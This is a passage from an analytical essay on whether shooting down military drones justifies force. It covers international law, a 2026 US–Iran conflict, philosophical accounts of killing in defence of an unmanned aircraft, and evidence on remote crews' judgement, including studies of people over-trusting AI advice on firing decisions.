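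Critics find it strange that a state would claim to be already at war and still write to the Security Council to justify using force. A commentary from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law made this point about Israel, which had argued similarly. The memo's answer is that the United States has long sent such letters during ongoing conflicts. The United States' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026) covered the whole war and reserved the right to take further action. There seems to be no public letter from either government specifically about the strikes of 30 and 31 May. Iran had written to the Council about American strikes on 7 May, calling them a breach of the ceasefire and of Article 2(4), according to ANA's *Iran Warns UN of “Catastrophic Risks” Over Escalating US Military Actions*.

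Lawyers have mostly argued about the war rather than the drone. The Jerusalem Post reported that more than 100 international law experts called the decision to start the war "a clear violation" of the Charter. Four other American lawyers published a reply, included in Just Security's reading list on the conflict, *The Iran–Israel–United States Armed Conflict In Focus Syllabus Supplement* (2026). If the first group is right, Iran was the state defending itself and could argue that American military drones were lawful targets even over international waters, though the ceasefire complicates that argument.

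Iran answered the strikes by firing two ballistic missiles towards bases in Kuwait that house American troops. US forces shot both down. Within about a day of losing an uncrewed aircraft, the United States was intercepting missiles aimed at people, the kind of escalation Helal's threshold is supposed to prevent. On 2 June American forces hit another drone control station on Qeshm, and by 6 June Iran said it was retaliating against American bases in Kuwait and Bahrain. Taft might reply that leaving the shootdown unanswered would have encouraged more of them, but the strikes didn't stop them. By 21 November Iran was claiming to have shot down its 19th MQ-1, according to Press TV's *IRGC shoots down 19th US MQ-1 drone over Sirik Island* (2026).

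### Does it matter that nobody was on board?

| Incident | Whose life was at risk | Armed attack on the court's test? | Armed attack on the American view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran shoots down a Global Hawk, 2019 | Nobody's | Very doubtful | Yes, if the drone was in international airspace |
| A Russian fighter hits a Reaper, March 2023 | The Russian pilot's | Very doubtful | Arguable, if recklessness is enough |
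| A Turkish drone approaches US troops, October 2023 | The troops' | Arguable, because a strike seemed imminent | Yes, because a strike seemed imminent |
| Iran shoots down an MQ-1, 2026 | Nobody's, though attack drones may have threatened ships' crews | Very doubtful for the MQ-1 alone | Yes, if the drone was over international waters |

Under the court's test, the absence of a pilot matters a great deal, because harm to a pilot is the most obvious thing that could make an attack on one aircraft grave. In the American view, the absence of a pilot does not affect whether a state may respond, although it may affect how much force the state needs.

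In practice, American presidents have considered whether Americans were hurt. Trump said in 2019 that it would have made a "big, big difference" if the Iranians had hurt an American, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo had reportedly warned Iran beforehand that a single US casualty would bring a military response. The United States also didn't always respond with force when it lost drones over Syria and Yemen. The strikes of May 2026 are the exception among these cases, but they came during a war, when ships were also at risk, so they are poor evidence that the United States would bomb a country it was at peace with over one drone.

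No international court has ruled on an attack on an unmanned aircraft. The International Court of Justice has said that the mining of a single warship might be enough to justify self-defence, but that doesn't help much with drones. A warship has a crew and is very expensive, and the judges didn't say which of the two mattered. If the cost of the damage counts, a state that loses a $220 million Global Hawk has a much stronger case for striking back than one that loses a small quadcopter.

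No court has decided whether many small losses can add up to an armed attack. In the Oil Platforms case, the judges considered the incidents together before finding that they did not, which suggests that a worse series might have been enough. A country at peace that lost a drone over international waters every week, with nobody hurt, would have a stronger case for striking back than the United States had in 2019. It could at least show more easily that another attack was coming.

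## Is it right to kill in defence of a machine?

A crew can have legal authority to kill a gunner who is shooting at its drone and still be morally wrong to do so. Philosophers disagree about why soldiers may kill anyone, but on the leading accounts the loss of an empty aircraft isn't enough to justify a death. Killing the gunner can be justified if people who depend on the drone are in danger, or if the gunner is taking part in a larger wrongful attack.

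Most philosophers who write about drones ask whether a crew may kill from safety at all. Few discuss a crew returning fire, so any judgement of the gunner has to rely on their more general arguments.

### Kahn's argument from mutual risk

In *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002), the Yale law professor Paul Kahn argues that soldiers are morally innocent, because they don't choose which wars their governments start and have little choice about fighting once they are ordered to. He then asks why other soldiers may kill them. He answers that the soldiers on each side endanger those on the other, and so have a right of "self-defense within the conditions of mutual imposition of risk" (quoted by the philosopher Jeff McMahan in *Foreword to Killing by Remote Control*, 2012). On this view, a soldier may kill in self-defence or to protect fellow soldiers, whatever the war's aims.

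If only one side is in danger, the other side loses this licence. Kahn concludes that a strong state may still act, but only as the police would. Simpson (2015) explains the difference in *Super Soldiers and Technological Asymmetry*. In war, a pilot may bomb an outpost full of enemy soldiers who threaten nobody at that moment. The police must go after particular wrongdoers and try to arrest them, and they may kill only to stop an imminent threat to somebody's life.

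McMahan's main objection concerns humanitarian intervention. Troops who could stop a massacre in another country are under no threat until they go there, so they can't appeal to self-defence. Even then, the killers could avoid threatening the troops by ignoring them and carrying on with the massacre. Kahn allows intervention where two sides are already fighting each other, but that leaves out the massacre of people who can't fight back, which is the strongest case for intervening. The objection is hard to answer, because the danger to the rescuers surely isn't what makes it right to stop a massacre.

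Simpson objects instead that soldiers who try to arrest armed men have to go within range of their rifles. That makes the risk mutual again, even though its absence was the reason for policing in the first place. Simpson also expects more deaths on both sides if one side makes arrests while the other fights a war. A drone avoids part of this problem because its crew can wait safely for somebody to attack. But a drone can't arrest anyone, so people eventually have to go in on foot.

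### McMahan's argument from responsibility

A bank robber who shoots a guard reaching for a gun can't plead self-defence, because the robber had no right to rob the bank. McMahan (2004), in *The Ethics of Killing in War*, borrows this example from the philosopher Michael Walzer and uses it to argue against Walzer's own view that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill. He argues that soldiers who fight without a just cause are in the robber's position, and that the people they attack keep their right to life even when they fight back.

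On McMahan's account, killing a person in defence is permissible only if that person is liable to it, meaning that the killing would not wrong them. A person becomes liable by being morally responsible for an unjust threat. McMahan uses a science-fiction case to separate responsibility from dangerousness. A villain implants a device in a kidnapped woman's brain that forces her to hunt you down. By the time she catches up with you, the villain is bedridden on a respirator and can't call her off. You can escape only by shooting her or by taking the battery that powers the respirator. McMahan thinks that if you must kill one of them, it should be the villain, who no longer threatens anybody but is responsible for the situation.

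Real soldiers are rarely as helpless as the woman or as guilty as the villain. Governments deceive and coerce them, which McMahan treats as an excuse that reduces a soldier's responsibility without removing it. The less responsible a soldier is, the less harm others may do to him in defence. Even a fully responsible attacker may be killed only if the killing is necessary and proportionate.

This account does not depend on the pilot's safety. For example, a guard behind bulletproof glass may still shoot a robber who is about to kill a customer. Several other philosophers hold versions of this view, which is usually called revisionism because it revises the traditional equality between soldiers.

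Simpson argues that Kahn's paradox still applies in a more limited form. If one side's weapons are so poor that they hardly threaten the other, killing its soldiers may be disproportionate, however unjust their cause. That seems right as long as those soldiers threaten nobody else. It also shifts the question from the pilot's safety to what the gunner is threatening.

The account is hard to apply because soldiers in most wars believe their own side is in the right. A human crew watching a video feed can't see who is morally liable to attack, and McMahan concedes a similar point about preprogrammed weapons: "there are no sensors that can detect moral liability to attack."

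### The gunner and the empty drone

Suppose a gunner with a heavy machine gun opens fire on a Reaper, and nobody else is nearby.

The gun poses no danger to the crew in Nevada, but the Reaper carries missiles that endanger the gunner. On Kahn's account, therefore, only the gunner can appeal to self-defence. The crew could appeal to the defence of fellow soldiers, but only if the gunner threatens some. Otherwise it must behave like the police, who may not kill anyone for damaging an unoccupied vehicle.

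The answer depends largely on what counts as threatening fellow soldiers. If the gunner counts as a threat only when personally endangering someone, the crew is not permitted to shoot. If it is enough that the gunner's army endangers the crew's army somewhere, the crew is permitted to shoot in most wars. But on that broader reading, Kahn's paradox applies only to a country that has nobody at risk.

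On McMahan's account, the answer depends on who is firing and why.

| Who is firing at the drone | Kahn: may the crew kill? | McMahan: may the crew kill? |
|---|---|---|
| A soldier in an army waging an unjust war | Only if that army puts the drone's side at risk | Yes, if it is a necessary and proportionate way to stop the aggression |
| A soldier resisting an unjust invasion by the drone's owner | Only if that army puts the drone's side at risk | No, because the soldier has done nothing to become liable |
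| A villager outside the war who fears a strike on the house | No, because no life is at risk | Almost certainly not |

The soldier in the first row is liable to attack for taking part in the aggression, and the shots at the drone hardly matter. McMahan counts even soldiers who are asleep or far behind the lines as participants in one continuing attack, so this soldier would have been a legitimate target before firing a round.

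The villager is responsible only for a threat to an aircraft, and killing someone for that is disproportionate even if the threat is unjust. Fear is also a strong excuse, because the villager has watched an armed aircraft circle overhead and can't know what its crew intends. If the crew is about to attack the house unjustly, the villager's threat to the aircraft is justified and needs no excuse.

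The two accounts differ most in the second row. Kahn would let an invader's drone crew kill a defender as long as the defender's army can hit back. That is close to existing law, which applies the same rules to both sides, but it means that a country's resistance makes it permissible to kill the people resisting. McMahan's answer seems better as ethics, though few crews will decide that they are in the wrong.

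### Strawser's duty to send the drone

Bradley Strawser, an American philosopher and former Air Force officer, thinks that commanders often have a duty to use drones. The argument in *Moral Predators* (2010) has three premises:

1. Someone who orders another person to do something good must not expose that person to a risk of death, unless taking the risk helps to achieve the goal in a way that safer means can't.
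2. Flying over an enemy in a crewed aircraft exposes the pilot to a risk of death.
3. For some missions, a drone can do the job as well as a crewed aircraft, and without treating anyone more unjustly.

The commander must send the drone on those missions. For the same reason, an army with a bomb-disposal robot shouldn't send a soldier to cut the wires.

The argument assumes a just cause, since an unjust attack is not a good goal. It also assumes that a drone crew is no worse than a pilot at sparing civilians, which depends on how good remote crews' judgment is. McMahan accepts the conclusion for soldiers in a just war. But no one can restrict drones to those soldiers, and drones keep aggressors just as safe. The argument is about which aircraft to send, so it doesn't settle whether the world is better off with armed drones.

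Strawser's premises offer little support for killing to save a drone. He argues that commanders should send a drone because losing a machine is much less serious than losing a pilot, and a crew that kills to save the machine ignores that difference. Scarcity complicates this a little, because after Iran had destroyed dozens of Reapers, a commander who ran out of them might have had to send crewed aircraft instead. Saving a drone would then spare a pilot some risk later.

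### Critics of riskless killing

Grégoire Chamayou, a French philosopher, argued in *A Theory of the Drone* (2013) that drones turn war into a hunt. The people below can hide or run, but they can't fight the person who is trying to kill them. Soldiers may ordinarily kill without committing murder because they can be killed in return, but a drone crew claims the same right without facing that risk. Chamayou also argued that crews have trouble identifying combatants. People reveal that they are combatants by fighting, so where there is no combat, a crew has to guess from the way people live and move.

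The comparison with hunting leaves out what the target is doing. The Brooklyn Rail (2016), an American arts and politics journal, granted that extremely one-sided killing resembles extermination, but thought we might be less uneasy about it if the people killed were about to carry out ethnic cleansing or a major terrorist attack. Chamayou's point about evidence is stronger than the hunting comparison, though it is weaker in the case of the gunner, who has at least done something openly hostile. Still, people constantly watched by armed aircraft have an obvious reason to shoot at the aircraft. If firing at a drone identifies someone as a fighter, some of those identified will be people the drone provoked.

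Christian Enemark's *Armed Drones and the Ethics of War* (2013) asks whether killing without physical risk is war. War is a contest, and soldiers have long based their claim to a special status on their willingness to face death in it. If drone operators aren't taking part in a contest, they may not be entitled to the moral permissions that go with war.

One reply is that soldiers have been moving out of reach for centuries. *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2014) quotes Strawser's description of drones as the latest step in "removing a warrior ever farther from his foe", and adds that most of us accept the earlier steps. Courage is also a poor guide to whether killing is permissible, since a brave soldier can fight for a terrible cause. But if Enemark is right that some drone killing isn't war, the obvious alternative is that it's policing, so in those cases the crew may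 not kill the gunner to protect the aircraft.

Neil Renic's *Asymmetric Killing* (2020) makes the objection most carefully. Snipers and bomber crews have often killed people who had no way of hitting them, and Renic doesn't consider each such killing wrong, because the sniper belongs to an army whose members are at risk. The problem arises when a state fights a campaign only with drones, so that nobody on its side is at risk. Soldiers may normally kill enemies for belonging to the enemy force, whatever each person has done. Renic argues that this permission depends on a general condition of danger between the two sides, which a drone-only campaign removes.

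The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Asymmetric Killing* argues that Renic confuses asymmetry with moral wrongness. Even a militia that cannot hurt an American may be killing its neighbours every week, and those deaths can justify force against it. Renic's argument is stronger when the crew wants to protect the drone itself. In a drone-only campaign, shooting at drones may be the only way local people can strike at the country flying them. If the crew may kill them for that, the country creates its own reason for using the drone against them by sending it.

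In *Uninhabited Aerial Vehicles and the Asymmetry Objection* (2012), Jai Galliott replies to Strawser by returning to the decision to go to war. He argues that beyond a certain degree of asymmetry, a state may lose its justification for war and be justified only in some kind of policing. According to Simpson's summary, the reason is that war must be a last resort, and a state with an enormous technological lead can usually find some lesser way to deal with the wrong it has suffered. This presumption is useful but not reliable. Better aircraft don't give a state more influence over a militia's leaders, or make sanctions work against a weak enemy when they would otherwise fail.

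### Is the killing necessary?

Killing to save an aircraft is necessary only if nothing less harmful would save it. With a remote crew, something usually would.

When a machine gunner's shots miss the drone, the crew has enough time to attack the gun, but the crew could use the same time to climb or turn away. A guided missile usually arrives before the crew can do either. To save the drone from a missile by force, the crew would have to attack the battery before it fired, and at that point the crew could still turn the drone around.

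The crew might answer that it is shooting mainly to stay where it is, not to save the aircraft. That changes the test, because leaving would no longer achieve the aim. But the crew then has to explain why it needs to stay. During a routine survey of a road, it would be killing someone to finish on time. The crew has a serious reason if soldiers are walking along the road, but that reason is the soldiers' safety rather than the aircraft's.

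A crew fighting a just war can also argue that killing enemy soldiers helps to win it. This justification doesn't depend on the drone, and necessity limits it too. Simpson quotes the philosopher C. A. J. Coady, who holds that the right to kill enemy soldiers lasts only as long as the war's legitimate aims require it.

McMahan's account is harsher for a crew whose cause is unjust. Soldiers in an unjust war can generally save themselves by surrendering, so they don't need to kill. The crew of an unjustly used drone has even less need to kill, because it can fly the drone home without surrendering.

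### What is lost with the drone?

Proportionality requires the crew to compare the harm it would do with the harm it would prevent. If killing would prevent only the loss of property, almost no property is valuable enough to justify it. The law is a little more permissive in places, but it mostly lets guards kill to protect things that would endanger people in the wrong hands.

Governments can save lives by spending money, but that alone doesn't justify killing someone to protect an expensive machine. When the US Department of Transportation weighs up safety measures, it values preventing one death at more than $13 million. By that standard a $16 million Reaper is worth roughly one life, because the government could have spent the money on safer roads. But the standard limits what a government will spend to reduce risk. If it also justified killing, the police could shoot an embezzler to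 stop $16 million from leaving the country.

Losing the drone can also lead directly to deaths. Troops who relied on its surveillance may walk into an ambush, or the enemy may take a weapon from the wreck and use it. These harms count in full, weighted by how likely they are.

A vaguer claim, between these two, is that losing any drone will eventually lead to deaths somewhere. This is probably true of a force that can't replace its aircraft. But a commander who is one Reaper short will cancel the least important flight first, so the loss leads to far fewer deaths than an average Reaper prevents. Armies could also make this claim about every truck and radar they own, and a future shortage gives the crew no particular reason to think that killing this gunner will save anyone.

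### Arkin's case for waiting

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argues that a machine can wait longer than a soldier before shooting. A soldier who isn't sure whether a figure in a doorway is armed may die waiting to find out. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin points out that a robot needs little or no drive to preserve itself, so its commander can sacrifice it and nobody has to shoot before finding out whether someone is a threat. In a later paper, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he adds that such machines can "truly assume risk on behalf of the noncombatant", which soldiers learn to do but sometimes find too hard.

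Arkin was writing about future machines that would choose their own targets. The argument also applies to a Reaper, because it requires only that nobody is on board. If anything, it is easier to apply there, since a human crew would be holding fire, rather than software that had to recognise a civilian.

The argument is also a reply to an old complaint about safe warfare. During NATO's bombing campaign over Kosovo in 1999, Walzer wrote, "You can't kill unless you are prepared to die." McMahan finds the passage obscure but largely accepts one reading of it, that soldiers may not make themselves safer by shifting the danger onto civilians. He writes elsewhere that this happened over Kosovo. The Clinton administration, which had been hurt politically by the deaths of 18 American soldiers in Somalia, kept NATO's pilots above the range of Serbian anti-aircraft fire. No pilot died in combat, but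 from that height they couldn't identify and hit their targets as accurately.

A drone makes this trade unnecessary. Its crew can fly it low, look for as long as they like and accept that someone may shoot it down. If they instead kill whenever they suspect a threat to the drone, they shift danger onto civilians as NATO did, but without making a pilot safer.

The usual reply to Arkin is that losing the drone may lead to deaths later. This is a good reply if the crew can say who might die and roughly how. The Predator pilot at Uruzgan called it "conservative" to treat a doubtful convoy as a threat, whereas Arkin uses the word for holding fire when the target is uncertain. Both uses make sense. Waiting doesn't endanger the crew, but it can put the soldiers below in grave danger, so Arkin's argument is strongest when the drone is alone.

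### A drone alone, and a drone over a patrol

Suppose a Reaper is flying low under the clouds to film an empty mountain road. A truck-mounted gun fires at it and misses. To give the crew the strongest case for shooting back, assume that their side is fighting a just war and that the two people at the gun are enemy soldiers.

The crew could fire a Hellfire from 4 km away and destroy the gun about 12 seconds later, or it could leave. At cruising speed the Reaper covers nearly 5 km in a minute, which would take it out of the gun's range, though a lucky shot might hit it on the way. By leaving, the crew would lose only some film of an empty road. The gunners are liable in McMahan's sense, but killing them to protect the aircraft is unnecessary. To justify killing them, the crew would need to show that their deaths would help to end the aggression, and it would need to show this even if they had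 never touched the gun. If the crew isn't sure that the gunners are soldiers, it should leave.

Suppose now that a patrol of 12 soldiers is on the road, and the same gun is on the far side of a ridge, where it can hit the Reaper but not the soldiers. The chance of an ambush in the next hour is 2 per cent with the drone overhead and 10 per cent without it, and an ambush would kill three soldiers on average. These numbers are invented, but a commander has to make a similar estimate, if only roughly. Losing the drone would raise the risk of an ambush by 8 percentage points, which adds 0.08 × 3 = 0.24 expected deaths.

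That is a real danger, but the soldiers may have other ways to reduce it. If they can take cover until another drone arrives, and that removes two-thirds of the extra risk, losing the Reaper adds only 0.08 expected deaths. The crew would then be killing two people to spare the patrol a small risk that it could mostly avoid by stopping. A crew that is confident the gunners are enemy soldiers in an unjust war might still be justified in killing them, but it would be better to tell the patrol to halt.

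The calculation changes if the ambush has already begun. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that three more soldiers will die if the drone is shot down, and a 10 per cent chance if it stays to help. Losing it then adds 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 expected deaths. The soldiers can't wait, and the crew can't withdraw the drone without abandoning them. If the gunners are shooting at the drone to help the ambush, they share responsibility for it, and the crew may kill them.

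On McMahan's account, the deaths of people responsible for an unjust attack weigh less than the deaths of their victims, so a defender may kill two murderers to save one person. It therefore doesn't matter that 1.2 is less than two. Kahn would reach the same verdict because the soldiers on the road are fighting under mutual risk and the crew is defending them.

Both verdicts depend on a link between the gun and the ambush. The crew may have good evidence of that link, such as a radio intercept or shots that begin at the same moment as the ambush. Without such evidence, the crew might be killing a frightened villager who happened to fire at the wrong time, and leaving the patrol in as much danger as before.

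### Crews within the enemy's reach

Drone pilots in Ukraine are often in danger, although the argument about riskless killing depends on the pilot being safe. Both armies look for FPV pilots because a trained crew is harder to replace than its drones.

Rubicon, a drone organisation that Russia's defence ministry set up in 2024, became known in 2025 for hunting Ukrainian drone crews and their supply vehicles. Ukraine hunted Russian crews too, and its points scheme gave units more points for killing a drone operator than for killing an infantryman.

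A drone crew's work tends to reveal its position. The enemy can trace its radio signals, spot its antenna, or follow a reconnaissance drone back to where it lands. Fibre-optic cable removes the drone's radio signal, but someone still has to bring drones and batteries to the crew by road. Neither army publishes casualties for its drone crews, so it is hard to say whether their work is more dangerous than an infantryman's.

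Even with large drones, some of the people who operate them are within the enemy's reach, such as the local crews who launch and land them. So was anyone inside the Iranian control stations that the United States bombed in 2026. The crew in Nevada is far safer because the enemy lacks suitable weapons to attack it, but that could change.

Drone crews in Ukraine face real danger, which largely answers the complaint that they kill without risk. That danger does less to justify killing in defence of a drone. An infantryman who fires a shotgun at an FPV drone is trying to survive, and his shot can't hurt the pilot several kilometres away. The pilot is in danger from other people in the infantryman's army. Kahn's account therefore permits the pilot to kill the infantryman only on its broader reading, under which it is enough that the two armies put each other at risk.

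On McMahan's account, the pilot's exposure doesn't affect who is liable, but it can affect how much harm the loss of a drone would do. The crew may be using a reconnaissance drone to watch the approaches to their own cellar, or its memory may hold the coordinates of its launch site. A soldier who brings it down, or is about to pick up the wreck, may then endanger the crew's lives, which gives the crew a much better reason to shoot.

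The pilot of an ordinary FPV drone has no such reason. The pilot was going to destroy the drone anyway, and steering it into the soldier who is shooting at it destroys it a few seconds sooner. If killing the soldier is justified, the justification must be something other than defending the drone.

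## Do remote crews judge better or worse than people under fire?

Nobody has compared the judgement of remote crews with that of people under fire on similar decisions. The nearest evidence compares drones with crewed aircraft. In Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011, a drone attack was about ten times as likely to harm civilians as an attack by a crewed aircraft. This suggests that safety alone does not make a crew careful, but distance is only one possible cause of the difference. The main analyst of those attacks thinks most of the harm came from mistaking civilians for fighters.

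### Two predictions

The case for remote crews is that fear and haste cause mistakes. A crew in Nevada won't die if it waits another minute, so it can zoom in, consult an analyst or let a doubtful target go, much as Arkin hopes machines will. If this is right, remote crews should attack the wrong people less often, at least when they have time to spare.

Critics answer that distance makes killing too easy. Campo (2015), in *Distance in War*, quotes two ethicists who wrote that drone operators shoot at blips on a screen, "not fully consciously aware that these blips are human beings." Critics also argue that crews make more errors because a camera shows too little of the scene.

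A crew's willingness to kill doesn't show how accurately it identifies targets, so the two need separate evidence. A crew that hates killing can still mistake a farmer for someone burying a bomb.

### Ten times as likely

The Afghan figures come from Larry Lewis, an analyst with access to classified records of US air operations. He studied attacks from mid-2010 to mid-2011 for a division of the Joint Staff. The Pentagon released only the executive summary of his study, in June 2013. According to the extract in Geographical Imaginations' *Drones and civilian casualties in Afghanistan* (2013), drones caused about as many civilian casualties per incident as crewed aircraft, but were "an order of magnitude more likely to result in civilian casualties per engagement".

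The two halves of that finding are compatible because they measure different things. Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder* includes a message in which Lewis defines an engagement as any use of force against a target, and an incident as an engagement that harms civilians. A drone attack was therefore ten times as likely as an attack by a crewed aircraft to harm civilians, but the attacks that did so harmed about the same number with either type of aircraft.

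Ackerman (2013), reporting the study for the Guardian, wrote that drones had caused ten times more civilian casualties. The study doesn't show that, because crewed aircraft attacked far more often. Drones accounted for only 5 or 6 per cent of the weapons that aircraft released in Afghanistan at the time. Suppose crewed aircraft carried out 950 attacks and drones 50, and that 2 per cent of the crewed attacks harmed civilians, against 20 per cent of the drone attacks. Crewed aircraft would have harmed civilians 19 times and drones 10 times. At three casualties each time, the totals would be 57 and 30, so drones would have caused fewer casualties despite being ten times as risky per attack.

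Several things besides judgement could explain part of the gap. Commanders may have given drones more ambiguous targets, such as a few men digging beside a road, and sent jets to firefights where troops could point out the enemy. A drone also tends to stay and film the aftermath, so someone is more likely to notice a dead civilian than after a jet has left. And drones fired so rarely that a few bad attacks could have changed the ratio considerably.

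Counting strikes by type of aircraft also probably makes drones look better than they should, because jets and helicopters often attacked targets that a drone crew had been watching for them. Such a count would presumably list Uruzgan, where helicopters fired, as a strike by crewed aircraft.

Outsiders can't settle any of this because, as the political science blog Duck of Minerva pointed out, they don't know how the study defined "civilian" or "casualty", or what data it used. Even so, according to the blog, the finding might well be right, since the Pentagon had little reason to exaggerate civilian casualties. That seems fair, and it would also take a lot of confounding to remove a tenfold difference entirely.

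Even perfect figures would not show whether remote crews judge better or worse than people under fire. The insurgents had few weapons that could reach a jet at altitude, so the comparison is largely between two fairly safe groups, drone crews and jet crews. Soldiers on the ground were under fire most often, and most civilian casualties occurred in self-defence situations, so being in danger did not guarantee accuracy either.

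In an article with Sarah Holewinski, who ran an organisation that campaigns for civilians in war, Lewis gave limited training, rather than distance, as one reason for the gap. Drone operators and analysts had learned too little about how to avoid harming civilians, and with demand for drones rising, every extra hour of training meant an hour less flying.

### Thirty times worse, or slightly better

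Near the end of the Obama presidency, Zenko and Wolf calculated in *Are Drones More Precise Than Manned Aircraft?* that a drone strike was roughly thirty times as likely to kill a civilian as a strike by a crewed aircraft. They averaged three organisations' counts of drone strikes and deaths, and used the campaigns in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria for crewed aircraft. They admitted that no wholly reliable source existed for any of these figures.

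A reply in Just Security objected that Zenko and Wolf had compared more than seven years of drone strikes, during which the strikes became much more precise, with less than two years of bombing in Iraq and Syria. They had also included the Pentagon's own casualty estimates in the figures for Iraq and Syria but not in those for drones. Those estimates were low. By January 2015, after about five months of bombing, the Pentagon had looked into 18 allegations of civilian casualties and dismissed 13 as not credible.

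In the reply's comparison of the campaigns from 2014 to 2016, there were 33 per cent more civilian casualties per strike in Iraq and Syria, where crewed aircraft carried out most of the strikes, than in the drone strikes.

A result that ranges from thirty times worse to slightly better is weak evidence about the people at the controls, because the campaigns differed in too many other ways. Some of the drone strikes were planned attacks on individuals in countries where the United States had no troops, while aircraft over Iraq and Syria were supporting armies fighting for towns.

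Comparing one drone campaign with another is more revealing. *Drone Strikes in Pakistan*, Lewis's report for CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military, found that strikes there were more likely to harm civilians than the military's drone strikes in Afghanistan. Crews were far away in both campaigns, so distance can't account for the difference. Lewis concluded that the choice of aircraft matters less than whether a force knows what usually leads to civilian casualties and plans around it.

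### Does distance make killing easier?

Rutchick and colleagues (2017) tested whether distance makes killing easier. Volunteers operated a machine that they believed was killing ladybirds, though none died. Some had the machine in front of them, while others worked it remotely. According to Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier*, those in the same room as the machine tried to kill fewer ladybirds.

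Remote volunteers who thought the machine was in another state did not kill significantly more than those who thought it was in another room. The researchers concluded that the effect was "driven more by psychological remoteness than spatial distance".

If that holds for people, a pilot who bombs a building from 20,000 feet is comparable to a volunteer in the other room. The experiment would then give no reason to expect a crew in Nevada to kill more readily than a bomber pilot, though it might suggest that both would kill more readily than a soldier with a rifle. In any case, killing ladybirds is very different from killing people. The volunteers had no orders, no training and no comrades to protect, and they had not watched their targets' family life beforehand, as drone crews may.

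Crews say that killing affects them. Campo, an Air Force officer who had flown both F-16s and drones, interviewed 111 members of Predator and Reaper crews in 13 squadrons, all of whom had killed. Ninety-four per cent reported an emotional, social or cognitive reaction to their first kill, and every interviewee rejected the comparison with a video game. One crew member who had killed from both a conventional aircraft and a Reaper told Lee that the body reacted the same way in both, with a dry mouth and a sick feeling in the stomach (*Reaper Distance Paradox and Remote Air Operations*, 2019).

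About 4 per cent of Campo's interviewees had avoided a strike because they didn't want to kill, and half of those had hidden it from their superiors. Twenty-two described being told to strike when something felt wrong. They asked questions, worked out the situation for themselves and proposed or demanded an alternative. All were convinced they had prevented civilian casualties or other unintended damage.

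Those 22 accounts are the best evidence for the calm-judgement prediction, because they describe crews using their time just as predicted. But people told these stories about themselves to a fellow officer. A crew that ignored its doubts and killed a civilian would be less eager to talk about it, and may never have learned of the mistake. Campo had no comparison group and acknowledged that the study couldn't show whether drone crews react more or less strongly than other pilots or snipers, though it does make it hard to believe that most crews feel nothing.

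### Watching someone for weeks

A fighter pilot may see a target for 20 minutes. Neal Scheuneman, a sensor operator who retired from the US Air Force in 2019, said that drone crews watched a target "for days, weeks and even months" and saw him play with his children, according to Hot Air's *The casualties at the other end of the drone kill* (2022), which reprinted part of a New York Times investigation. An intelligence analyst described in The Intercept (2021) watched a man walk his children to school every day, and had come to feel some sympathy for him by the day he was to be killed.

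Johnston Huntington and Eckert (2022) argue that distance makes drone crews safer, but that long watching gives them an intimate knowledge of the target that leaves them emotionally vulnerable.

The evidence on how common this is only partly matches the stories. Campo found no appreciable difference in reactions between crews who had tracked a target for a long time and those who hadn't. The strongest reactions came when friendly troops were in danger, or when a strike harmed or nearly harmed civilians or their property. In 2012 a New York Times reporter interviewed a dozen pilots, sensor operators and analysts. All of them spoke of intimacy with Afghan family life, but none admitted to feelings about Afghans that kept them awake at night (Common Dreams, 2012). Serving crew talking to a reporter on a military base might well play down such feelings. Still, long watching probably does some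 people serious psychological harm without much changing the average reaction.

It is also unclear whether watching a target for a long time improves a crew's judgement. It should help the crew learn who lives in a house and when the children leave. But if the crew has been told from the start that a man it is watching is a terrorist, it can spend a month interpreting everything he does as terrorist activity. Eight hours of watching did not prevent the mistaken strike in Kabul in 2021.

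### Following bad advice

Remote crews rarely judge alone, and software increasingly provides some of the advice they receive. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how easily such advice changes people's minds.

The participants played drone operators. In each of 12 rounds they saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, four marked as enemies and four as civilians. One image then came back without its mark, and they had to remember whether it had been an enemy or a civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, they could change it, and then they chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them beforehand that mistakes could kill children. The robot said when it introduced itself that it could make mistakes, and its opinions were in fact random.

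| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision on firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, people did worse than chance after the robot disagreed with them. The robot's appearance hardly mattered. People changed their identifications in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a humanoid that talked and gestured, and in 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a machine that only displayed its answer in a text box.

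Holbrook and colleagues warn that the task is nothing like real military target identification, and want the work repeated with soldiers and police. They deliberately made it hard, and participants were only about 55 per cent confident in their first answers. Those who kept their answers had been more confident than those who changed them (66 per cent against 49 in the first experiment). A trained crew with an hour of clear video might therefore change its mind less often than the participants did, though a crew with a few seconds of blurred video might not.

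The experiments also had no group that was in danger or could see the targets with their own eyes. They show that uncertain people rely on advice, but they couldn't test whether remote people rely on it more.

The participants were less willing to abandon a judgement that the people in the image were civilians than a judgement that they were enemies. In that respect they behaved better than some real crews have. The Predator crew at Uruzgan did roughly the opposite, passing on reports of rifles and playing down reports of children. But the participants had no soldiers to protect and no reason to hope for a target, so the experiment couldn't reproduce the effects of those pressures.

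*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study from November 2025, gave participants ethical dilemmas in a military setting, with advice from either a robot or a human. Many doubted the robot's moral understanding, and one called it "useful for intel" but didn't trust its advice. None said they had followed it blindly. This is only weak evidence against the earlier results, because people seldom say that about themselves, and what they did is better evidence than what they wrote. The study was also about moral advice, which people may trust less than identification. Someone may reject a computer's advice on whether five deaths are worse than one and still trust it to tell whether a grey shape is a rifle. For drone crews, trust in identification is more dangerous, because a false identification can make an unlawful strike look lawful to everyone involved.

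Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think for a set time before they see the software's recommendation, or showing it only when they ask. This has worked in an experiment on planning healthy meals. A remote crew would often have time for this, but troops in a firefight usually wouldn't.

### What the work does to crews

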